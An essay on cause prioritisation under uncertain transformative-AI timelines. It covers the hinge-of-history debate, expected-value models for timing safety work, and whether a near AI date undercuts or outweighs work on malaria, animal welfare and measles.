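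Economic growth is also unusually fast. MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so this rate can't last. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. He accepts all this as strong evidence that the present is unusual. He is still unsure whether the decisive time is now or a few centuries from now, and being early in history can't settle that. To show that there is a near-term deadline, we need evidence about particular technologies and when they will arrive.

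In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects to how MacAskill sets up the base rate. MacAskill assumes, as part of the claim he tests, that an astronomical number of people will exist in the future. But if we knew that, preventing extinction would not be urgent. Those who think the present is decisive think so because humanity might not survive it. Mogensen suggests that the claim should be about the *expected* number of future people.

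Uncertainty about how many people will ever live changes the calculation considerably. Suppose there is an even chance that the total will be 10 or 1,000. Your chance of being the most influential person is then the average of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, or about 5 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that only 10 people will ever live. Using the expected population of 505 instead would wrongly give 1 in 505, or 0.2 per cent. Mogensen shows that if there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least thirteen orders of magnitude greater than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

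That works out at about 1 in 77,000. Raising it to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600, instead of ten million. Even after Mogensen's correction, the claim needs stronger evidence than informal arguments can easily provide, but the correction removes the objection that no realistic evidence could be enough.

MacAskill's second argument is an induction from history. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves, thought slavery natural, and could do nothing about asteroids or any other threat to humanity. Such a person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on improving the distant future. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the idea of a nuclear winter, and people could do little about risks from AI. Since knowledge has made each period more influential than the last, MacAskill expects future people to be more influential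 than we are.

Mogensen replies that this trend is the wrong one for deciding whether to spend or invest. If a dollar does ten times as much good today as it did in 1920, whether it is spent directly or invested, the trend gives no reason to prefer investing. He also thinks the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to treat changing a society's values in ways that last for centuries as direct spending.

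Someone who believes in a deadline can reply more simply that passing money to wiser people in 2200 helps only if people are alive then and can still do something about the risk. The induction relies on a long future in which knowledge keeps accumulating, which a near catastrophe would prevent. So it can't be evidence against the catastrophe, though it remains a good reason to save if the danger turns out to be distant.

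### How MacAskill's view has changed

MacAskill's own view has changed considerably. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider how AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They think there is "a serious chance" that AI far smarter than people will arrive within ten years. A chapter on his earlier views, in an interview that year with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is titled "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He now believes that humanity is entering one of its most critical periods, and that decisions in the next few years could affect outcomes millions of years ahead.

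Part of his 2020 case has weakened. He complained that the evidence for a decisive moment generally didn't rest on data or trends, and there are now several years of measurements of how fast AI is improving. These measurements are disputed, though much better than what he had then. But they provide almost no evidence about whether the arrival of powerful AI would settle the future for good, which both the time of perils and value lock-in require.

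His new view is also weaker than the claim he rejected, because a period can be among the most critical in history so far without its people being among the million most influential who will ever live. He also doesn't think that survival is all that matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the common belief that everything depends on whether people align AI, and its list of challenges includes new weapons and the concentration of power. In January 2026, Forethought published *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay he wrote with Guive Assadi. If the value of the future varies greatly among the worlds in which humanity survives, then people can change *v* in Thorstad's models too, and raising it by a tenth in every future century would be worth as much as raising the chance of reaching those centuries by a tenth.

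## How to divide effort when the date is uncertain

Ord's median date for transformative AI, 2038, sits inside a very wide range. In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, the 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100. Nobody can plan around a range that wide by picking one year out of it, but a planner doesn't need a single year. It is enough to ask what a plan would achieve if the event came in 2028, or 2035, or 2060, and to weight each answer by the chance of that date:

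value of a plan = sum over all dates of (probability of the date × leverage of the plan if the event comes then)

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if the date falls in a given period, regardless of how likely that is. People may focus on early dates because they think an early date is likely, or because they expect their work to matter most if the date is early, even if they think this unlikely.

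### Why planning on the median goes wrong

Suppose plan A takes two years to have its effect and does 1 unit of good, while plan B takes six years and does 2.5 units. Either plan is worthless if the event comes first. The chance that it comes within two years is 8 per cent, and within six years 23 per cent. (These are close to Ord's own figures, which are 10 per cent within three years and about 20 per cent within five.)

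- Plan A is worth 0.92 × 1 = 0.92.
- Plan B is worth 0.77 × 2.5 = 1.93.

So B is worth about twice as much as A, despite a nearly one in four chance that it comes too late. If the two-year chance stays at 8 per cent, B is worth less than A only when the six-year chance exceeds about 63 per cent.

If the six-year chance is 60 per cent, B is still worth 1.0, which is more than A. Someone who treats the median date as the actual date will reject B as pointless, because the median falls before B is finished. The same mistake can also make a plan look too good. Suppose the median is ten years away and there is a 45 per cent chance that the event comes within nine. A nine-year plan that does 1.1 units of good is then worth about 0.6, but someone who assumes it will finish in time will count the full 1.1 and prefer it to A.

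B does 2.5 times as much good as A, so it is the better choice whenever its chance of being in time is more than 40 per cent of A's. Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 gave a 63 per cent chance of arrival before January 2033. Even that would not have ruled out a six-year plan begun that spring, though his team's November dates probably would.

Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He allows about five years for a book to have a real effect, including the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's schedule and at least a year to reach people. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, a book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to be distant. He had doubted whether to write *The Precipice* because advanced AI might be too close, and afterwards he thought there was no time for another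 book. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

The same is true of founding a research field, training students, completing a doctorate or rising through a government department. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. But his examples are all successes, and many new organisations and most books change very little, so the 2.5 in plan B has to be an average that includes the failures.

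Ord also warns against two mistakes that he considers common in government. One is to treat uncertainty as a reason to believe whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear. He expects that to happen only when the event is very close, and by then the slow and effective responses will no longer be available.

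### Where an extra unit of effort does the most

Leverage could be greatest when the event is neither very near nor very far off. A nearer date can raise leverage because fewer people will have had time to help, but if the event is three months away, there may be hardly anything left to do. If it is fifty years away, governments and companies have decades to notice the problem and solve it without us. Where leverage peaks between these extremes depends on how the chance of success responds to effort.

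Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that the chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve. When people are badly unprepared, a little more preparation barely raises the chance. The chance then climbs steeply and levels off as it approaches certainty. On the standard (logistic) curve of this shape, a small amount of extra preparation raises the chance of success about 13 times as much when that chance is 50 per cent as when it is 2 per cent.

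One model has a single funder divide its money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and saving. For each possible date, the model multiplies its probability by the chance of success on that date. It then adds the results and searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030, using the modelers' best guesses for the other inputs.

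| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If the problem is harder, the funder should spend faster when the date is near and slower when it is distant. With decades to go, it can let its money grow until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but with a median date of 2030 there is no time for that.

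The amounts are of historical interest. The starting sum of $4 billion partly reflected the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks. The model also has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he gave each at least five minutes' thought, "sometimes no more". The results about betting against one's own forecast are more useful. The model only occasionally recommends that someone who expects AI soon save money for the unlikely case in which it comes late. It does so when success is improbable now but a few decades of work would reach the steep part of the curve, other dangers are small in the meantime, and influence over developers either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. The opposite bet, spending fast although AI is probably distant, makes sense when research can't replace influence and influence is fading or getting more expensive.

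The curve is different if we don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose it is equally likely to take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years to solve. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and takes 90 researcher-years, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds the same amount but takes 900. Each researcher-year in the first stretch therefore raises the chance of success ten times as much as one in the second. On this view, extra work is worth more when the problem will have received less work by the time the event comes. This favours preparing for near dates, because they leave little time for work to accumulate.

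These two views agree that one's own work is worth less when the date is distant, because others will do a lot of work too, but they disagree about very near dates. If we know that the problem needs thousands of researcher-years, one more researcher-year before an event in 2027 is nearly worthless. But if the problem might turn out to be easy, that same year of work could be the most valuable of all.

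### Why the early case may deserve extra weight

The second view underlies the best-known argument for giving early dates more attention than their probability alone would justify. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within twenty years, with work aimed at AI arriving "later", in the fifty years after that. He gave several reasons why the soon case might deserve more work than it was getting:

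- People have a better idea of what will be useful in the near future.
- The later problem will receive far more work in total, so an extra unit adds less to it.
- Many people will be in a position to reduce late risks, but only those alive and working now can reduce early ones.

He also suspected that people avoid such work for a bad reason, which is that it will probably look like a waste in hindsight. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will seem to have wasted them in 99 cases out of 100.

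To compare the two kinds of work, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked.

| Quantity | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the soon case ÷ probability of the later case | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now to the soon case ÷ its relevance to the later case | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the later case will receive ÷ total for the soon case | 10 | 1.4–30 |
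| Work already done on the later case ÷ work already done on the soon case | 3 | 1–10 |

His first model includes only the direct effect of the work and multiplies the top three rows. The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on the soon case is therefore worth about three times as much as one on the later case, even though the later case is more than four times as likely.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone adds 1 per cent to all the work done so far on a problem, and the field grows exponentially, the total will still be 1 per cent higher whenever the event comes. Because the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1 per cent is worth the same whether the event comes in 2030 or 2070. The soon case's only advantage is that it has received less work so far, so adding 1 per cent takes less work. The medians now give 0.22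 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the soon case.

Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and he leans weakly toward more work on the soon case. The estimates don't support a much stronger conclusion, since the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate in every row and 153 with the highest.

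In 2015, the researchers defined "soon" as by 2035 and thought the later period several times as likely. Ord now forecasts that AI is more likely to arrive within the next twenty years than in the fifty after that. If the two cases were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would favour preparing for early AI by 15 to 1, and the second by 3 to 1. But far more people now work on AI safety, and many of them are preparing for AI within a decade, so the early case is much less neglected than it was.

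There are good reasons to give weight to late dates too, some of which Ord set out in a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project. Distant dangers are hard to foresee clearly, so work aimed directly at them now may be misdirected. Work that sets the direction of a field, improves people's skills or brings in more people is most valuable early, because its benefits have longer to build up. So people who expect a distant date still have useful work to do now, though it may be very different from what they would do if the date were close.

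### Forethought's three dates

The most detailed recent comparison is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note compares scenarios in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI. Progress comes mostly from better software and is extremely fast, so one company or government may get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. The world is much like today's, with no binding international agreements on the technology. Groups working on AI safety are rich because of their investments in AI companies, but they can't spend most of the money usefully in time.

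By 2035, different companies may be in front, and China might lead if it has learned to make its own advanced chips. Governments and businesses will have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. By 2045, the United States and China will be about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers will have had twenty more years to understand the problem, and slower progress after automation might give people time to put large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on it.

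The note separates two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* comes from lowering the risk that AI takes control from humanity, and *trajectory impact* from improving the future that follows if it doesn't. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version, includes a formula for the total, which in simpler notation is:

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

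*P*₀ and *P*₁ are the chances of avoiding a takeover without and with the action. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the corresponding values of the future if a takeover is avoided, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80 per cent and the future is worth 0.25 if one is avoided. Raising the chance to 82 per cent gains 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Raising the value to 0.26 instead gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

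So the leverage of work against takeover depends on how good the future would otherwise be, a factor most earlier discussion left out. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated this for the three dates by multiplying four probabilities. Each cell lists Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

| Chance of, given no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
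| Avoiding other catastrophes, mainly war and bioweapons | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of compromise between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

For the top row, Taylor gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of a decisive lead in the 2027 case, with a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it gets one. She gives China a 10 per cent chance of the lead, with about a 50 per cent risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. The combined risk is roughly 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2045 she lowers the American coup risk to 7 per cent, because slower progress gives institutions time to prepare, but raises China's chance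 of the lead to 50 per cent.

MacAskill thinks the future is worth much less than Taylor does, mainly because he doubts that people with good enough values will hold power. But both think it is worth most in the 2035 case. By Taylor's estimates, it is worth 1.29 times as much as in the 2027 case, and by MacAskill's, 1.54 times. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it in the 2027 case by about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

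(Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not the printed 0.14. With the corrected figure, the 2035 future is worth about 1.75 times the 2045 one, instead of 1.93 times.)

Whether a group can cut the risk by that much more in the early case depends on its resources. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after another eight years. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to act, and the risk would probably already be lower, leaving less for any one group to remove.

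Forethought therefore gives researchers and funders different advice. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on the early case, where skilled people are the scarce resource. Funders should aim nearer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years. More time lets them build organisations and train people. Later they might also pay for AI researchers, which they could add in large numbers without finding and training each one.

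For trajectory work, the advice is to focus on later dates such as 2045, because the chance of avoiding a takeover is probably higher then and there is more likely to be a good future to improve. The advice is tentative, because safety researchers now have influence through close ties to the leading companies, and they may lose much of it if governments take control of the projects or the lead passes to China.

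Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that the note's numbers are weak, and Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses". They had expected the future to look better the later AI arrived, but changed their minds mainly after considering how much more likely a Chinese lead becomes with delay. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 future highest, they say. They want readers to conclude that the value of the future belongs in the calculation.

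They are right about that, but ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 are small compared with the other factors. A six-year plan begun in January 2026 cannot reduce the risk in the 2027 case, however valuable the future is. The note also omits, by design, how likely each date is. A researcher who could cut the risk equally in both cases, but thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, should aim at 2027 even on MacAskill's figures, since 2 is more than 1.54.

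### How much to bet on an early date

Ord recommends hedging, by which he means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability warrants, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early date rather than hedging, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

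Betting on an early date has drawbacks if the date turns out to be late. The architecture behind today's language models did not exist nine years before Ord's essay. By 2035, nine years after it, different companies may be leading, unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI, and people who warned of imminent danger may have lost their credibility. Ord therefore advises against work that depends on present details, such as who runs which company, and against compromising one's values to please those now in charge.

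Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. He agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought that most people, or at least most of the skilled labour available, should still focus on early dates. He argued that this work can achieve more, partly because early dates are more neglected and partly because it is easier to design work for a world that has changed little. He also thought that early dates are riskier, that most work does more good where the risk is higher, and that people reason better about concrete, nearby problems.

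He also thinks early dates are likely. He put the chance that AI would fully automate its own research at roughly 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. He expects work that assumes an early date to remain fairly useful if the date is late, but work that assumes a late date to be less useful if the date is early.

His last point can change the answer by itself. Suppose work aimed at an early date does 1 unit of good if the date is early and 0.5 if it is late, while work aimed at a late date does nothing if the date is early and 1.2 units if it is late. The early work is better if the chance of an early date exceeds about 41 per cent, so it is the better choice on Greenblatt's 50 per cent but not on Ord's 20 per cent. If the early work did no good when the date was late, the chance would have to exceed about 55 per cent.

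Some work done in preparation for an early date may transfer badly to a later one, or even do harm. An AI company that expects powerful AI very soon can convince itself that it must build it first to make it safe, and then speed up the whole industry. Forethought agrees with Greenblatt that people who prepare for an early date can later turn to other problems, but points out that some work for later dates must start now because it takes years. Greenblatt has most sympathy for the objection that a large share of effort should go to improving the future rather than securing survival, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but he is very unsure.

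If each date needs its own projects, and success depends on the logarithm of the effort, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the best division gives each date a share of effort proportional to its probability multiplied by how much doubling the effort would help if that date turned out to be right. Ord and Greenblatt disagree more about these two numbers than about the principle.

Suppose a doubling helps twice as much for dates within five years as for later ones. The early dates then deserve two-thirds of the effort on Greenblatt's 50 per cent, and one-third on Ord's 20 per cent. For most of the effort to go to early dates on Ord's probabilities, a doubling would have to help more than four times as much there. (The two percentages also refer to different milestones.)

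The rule applies to everyone's combined effort. Someone with an unusual chance to help in one case can reasonably put all their time into it, as long as others cover the rest. If nearly all of a field is preparing for 2028, a foundation may do the most good by funding work that matures in 2036, even if it thinks 2028 is more likely. If the field has split its effort well, one more person would do about as much good working on either date, so they may as well choose the one that suits their skills.

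Climate change calls for a similar spread of effort. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a post on the EA Forum, observes that the most useful work differs between time-frames even within one risk: if climate change does enormous damage in the next decade, the cause will probably be a feedback that nobody foresaw rather than gradual warming. Emission cuts take decades, so they can do little to prevent a collapse of the Atlantic circulation in the 2030s but much more to prevent one late in the century. Preparation for an early collapse would include grain reserves and crops that can grow in a suddenly colder Europe. It would hardly change the chance that the circulation collapses, but it would make famine and war less likely to follow. Grain reserves would also help after a volcanic winter or a nuclear war, so they would have some value even if the circulation never collapses.

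## Whether other goals lose their value or can wait

A foundation that stops buying bednets to fund AI safety could defend the change in two ways. It could claim that a near-term deadline *undercuts* the nets, so that they would do almost no good. Or it could claim that safety work *outweighs* them, because the nets are as useful as ever but the same money does more good when spent on survival. If only the second claim is right, some children will die whom the nets would have saved, and the foundation has to argue that the gain is worth it.

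The outweighing argument depends on how much survival is worth and how far an extra dollar lowers the risk, and both are very uncertain. The undercutting argument needs no view about the far future, so if it worked, it would persuade even someone who cares only about the people and animals alive today. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, including the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, examined three versions of the undercutting argument as applied to AI and were sceptical of them all.

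### If AI solves the other problems

Suppose aligned superintelligence arrives in 2031 and soon invents a perfect malaria vaccine and cell-grown meat that costs a fraction as much as chicken. Until then, a charity working on malaria or animal welfare would be making slow, expensive progress on problems that AI was about to solve almost for free. Members of the effective altruism movement debated this in a forum thread called *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* One commenter, Yarrow, said a main reason to keep working on poverty and animal welfare is that it's uncertain when such AI will arrive.

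The Rethink Priorities researchers add that five years of benefits are worth having even if AI then takes over. They also say that if AI will solve everything, it will solve AI safety too, so the argument for waiting would undercut safety work as well. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because work on malaria can be postponed until there is an AI that people can trust, but making the first such AI trustworthy has to be done before then.

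Their better reply is that intelligence removes only some obstacles. Somebody has to invent a solution, make it practical and get it to the people who need it. For any problem, they suggest asking how many kinds of obstacle stand in the way, whether AI is good at overcoming each kind, and whether opponents will be using AI too. The number matters because if AI has an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles, it has only a 41 per cent chance of solving the problem.

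| Obstacle | Malaria | Factory farming |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | New drugs, vaccines and nets, where AI should help a lot | Cheap meat grown from cells, where AI should also help a lot |
| Economic | Paying for delivery in poor countries | Building a new industry that can match the old one on price |
| Cultural | Fairly small, since almost everyone wants malaria gone | Large, since many people hesitate to eat substitutes |
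| Political | Aid budgets and wars | Meat companies that will use AI to defend their position |

Malaria is the more promising case for AI, because no industry profits from the disease. But technology is only part of the problem even there. The World Health Organization's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them children under five in Africa. Spending on malaria that year was $3.9 billion, 42 per cent of the target for 2025. So even a very effective new vaccine would face the shortage of money that already limits the use of existing tools.

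Factory farming is a harder case. The researchers originally argued that it would take years to build enough plants to make cultured meat competitive. A reader replied that AI could skip much of the development, that investors would be far richer, and that companies could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. The researchers conceded the point and argued instead that consumer reluctance or legal restrictions might hold cultured meat back. They were unsure even of this, because very cheap cultured meat might change the culture quickly.

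An aligned AI might also not try to end factory farming. If it does what most people now want, it could make the farms cheaper to run and much larger. In *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) asked what people would want to know before giving away $20 million. Kevin Xia wanted to know how likely it is that a future in which AI goes well for humans also goes well for other sentient beings. If that is unlikely, changing laws and attitudes before AI arrives could be worth more than it would be in a world without AI.

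If this argument is right, some work does become pointless. A research programme that will deliver a new malaria drug in 2040 looks like a poor investment if AI can probably design a better one in 2032, since drug design is mostly a technical problem and the programme would help nobody in the meantime.

### If a catastrophe makes them pointless

The second version starts from the opposite expectation, that misaligned AI will kill everyone. If that happens in 2031, a girl saved by a bednet in 2026 will live only five more years. On this view, even a donor who cares only about poor children should put everything into preventing an AI catastrophe.

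But the threat reduces the value of saving her only in proportion to its probability. A 10 per cent chance of extinction removes at most 10 per cent of the expected value, and slightly less if the catastrophe comes later, because she has some years of life first. If she would otherwise have lived another sixty years, a 10 per cent chance of extinction in year five reduces her expected remaining years by about 9 per cent.

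The argument nearly succeeds at much higher probabilities. With a 90 per cent chance of extinction in year five, she can expect only about 18 per cent of those sixty years. Few people who argue from a deadline are that pessimistic, and Ord's estimate of the risk from AI over the whole century is 1 in 10.

The Rethink Priorities researchers compare AI with nuclear war, which would also make most other work pointless, though hardly anyone concludes that all other work should stop. They accept that most estimates of the AI risk are far higher, but consider this a difference of degree. They also point out that people survive some AI catastrophes, for instance under a permanent tyranny or in a world with far more factory farms. The threat of AI would make work that reduces the chance of those outcomes more valuable.

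### If AI changes too much to plan for

The third version doesn't depend on AI being either wonderful or disastrous. Advanced AI could change what things cost, which laws can pass and what people value, so a plan made today may make no sense in ten years. On this view, it would be better to save money, keep options open and start again once the new world is easier to understand.

Waiting for better information is always tempting, but the researchers doubt that AI justifies it in every case. Some knowledge will probably last, such as whether chickens can suffer and what makes them suffer. If work in a field stops, the field also loses its experts and may have nobody left to restart it. If radical uncertainty makes planning useless, it should make planning for AI safety useless too.

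They also suggest that if we have no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out, leaving the original plan as the best choice. This reasoning works when AI could make a project either more or less effective, but it fails when AI would most likely make the project irrelevant, because no equally likely gain balances that loss.

History gives some reason to keep pursuing other goals. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life gone, civilisation reduced to barbarism, or a single government ruling the world. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered after the atomic bomb. The Industrial Revolution transformed the world, but campaigns for democracy and against slavery that began before it still shaped what followed. One failed prediction and one favourable example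 are too little evidence to judge how disruptive AI will be, but they make it unsafe to assume that a transformation erases everything people did before it.

The argument that other goals lose their value is strongest against slow projects that depend on present conditions. A twenty-year plan for a country's hospitals may be nearly worthless if AI transforms medicine next year, but excellent if that takes until 2046.

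### How much value a near date removes

Suppose a project would bring equal benefits every year for 20 years, but AI arrives after five years and ends them. The project then keeps a quarter of its value. A bednet handed out now lasts about three years, so it would keep all of its value.

When AI's arrival date is uncertain, the share of its value that a project keeps is the probability that AI has not yet arrived, averaged over the project's lifetime. The table applies this to two forecasts described earlier, with linear interpolation between their published figures.

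| Project | AI arrives after exactly five years | Ord's forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benefits for 20 years | 25% | About 65% | About 40% |
| Bednet lasting three years | 100% | About 95% | About 85% |

The long project keeps much more of its value on either forecast than on a fixed date of five years, because AI might arrive later than that. The November forecasts from Kokotajlo's team would lower the figures in the last column. All the percentages also rest on the pessimistic assumption that no benefit survives the arrival of AI. If AI instead arrived after five years with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a 45 per cent chance of solving the problem and a 45 per cent chance of leaving it much as it was, the 20-year project would keep about 59 per cent of its value.

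Recent malaria figures are consistent with health programmes bringing benefits within a year or two, before most of the forecast dates for advanced AI. Reported cases in Malawi fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026), and the head of the national programme partly credited nets that it handed out in 2024 and 2025. In Burkina Faso, malaria deaths fell by 44 per cent in one year, from around 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Weather and changes in reporting can also move such numbers from year to year, so they don't measure what the programmes achieved.

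One reader of the Rethink Priorities analysis thought it had argued against too extreme a claim. The reader said AI might cut the value of other work by 50 to 90 per cent without making it useless, and that even if work on factory farming kept 30 per cent of its value, the loss could justify moving a lot of money elsewhere. Clatterbuck agreed that AI could greatly reduce the value of many projects, but she didn't want to replace one general rule with a milder one, because AI can also make a project more valuable. The table supports her objection to a general rule, since the same forecast reduces one project's value by about 5 per cent and another's by 35 per cent.

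### Whether outweighing is the real argument

The most serious objection to the analysis came from a commenter who accepted most of it. The commenter agreed that lots of other work is about as valuable as it was before, but said this hardly matters because the main reason to prioritise AI is its great importance. The researchers had expressly left that argument out. Another reader worried that people would ask whether their current work was useless instead of whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

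Clatterbuck replied that the team had wanted a manageable question. If other projects were never undercut but always outweighed, she said, the question of undercutting wouldn't matter. But she doubted that they were always outweighed, because there might be very large opportunities in factory farming or climate change that AI would do little to address, and AI might raise the stakes of other work. The commenter was sceptical about the second possibility, since an idea that looks good when people ignore AI will rarely look much better once they consider it.

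Biological weapons are a plausible exception. Making their ingredients harder to buy does only moderate good while few people know how to build such weapons. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main barrier, and controlling them becomes much more valuable.

A near date for transformative AI can weaken the case for working on other existential risks. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one is 22 per cent over the next 50 years but only 7 per cent over the next 15. If AI will transform international politics in 15 years, work that makes nuclear war less likely under present conditions addresses about a third as much risk. This assumes AI doesn't raise the yearly risk in the meantime, which it could.

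The commenter is right that outweighing is the stronger argument, but it depends much less than undercutting does on a near date. If AI matters because its effects will be enormous, it matters regardless of whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060, and the date mainly affects which work to do and when. The undercutting argument works only if the date is close. It also makes closing every other programme easier to justify, because it doesn't require comparing marginal returns.

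Some people would change the list of goals rather than choose among the old ones. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the effective altruism movement should help the whole transition to advanced AI go well, rather than return to its classic causes or focus only on AI safety. This would include work on neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and their power to persuade. In a discussion of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a commenter suggested that animal advocates might bet heavily on futures with transformative AI, because animals' prospects without it are so bad. On that view, a near date for transformative AI changes how people should pursue animal welfare but gives them no reason to drop it.

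### Which goals can wait

A goal may keep its value and still be able to wait. Postponing it does little harm if little is lost in the meantime and people can resume it later just as easily. Much of pure mathematics meets both conditions, as long as enough mathematicians remain. Building a larger particle accelerator probably does too.

Malaria control fails the first condition. The 610,000 deaths in 2024 come to about 1,700 a day. If aligned AI ends most disease in 2035, a child who dies in 2034 misses all of it, which makes it more important to keep that child alive until then. (For the same reason, delaying beneficial AI would also cost lives.)

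Measles vaccination is hard to postpone because new children need it every year. A country that stops for five years has to reach all the children it missed and fight outbreaks as well. Measles deaths fell to an estimated 72,000 in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2000, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). Yet more than 29 million children lacked full protection, and 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks, including 11 that had previously eliminated the disease. Malaria can return too. Cases in southern Africa have risen over the past two years and several countries have lost earlier gains, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), which attributes this to climate change and funding cuts.

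Pausing a program can free much less money than it seems to. Suppose a network of clinics costs $10 million a year, and restarting it after five years costs an extra $30 million because the nurses have left and disease has spread. The pause frees $50 million at first, but only $20 million after the restart, and neither figure accounts for the deaths during the pause.

Some losses can't be reversed later, even with more money. WHO reports that cuts in foreign aid have forced countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys. Those countries can run new surveys later, but they can't measure infections in the years they missed. Lost species are even harder to recover. Sometimes a cheap step now lets institutions postpone the expensive work. Storing seeds from a threatened plant keeps open the chance of restoring it in 2050, and recording the last speakers of a language lets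 linguists study it after those speakers have died.

Extinction is irreversible, as people who argue from a deadline often stress, but so is each death from malaria, so the two have to be compared by size. WHO estimates that newer tools such as better nets and vaccines helped to prevent a million malaria deaths in 2024. If halting all malaria control for five years led to an extra million deaths a year, five million people would die, or about 0.06 per cent of everyone alive. Even a donor who ignored future generations and counted every death equally should then accept the halt if the roughly $20 billion it freed lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points.

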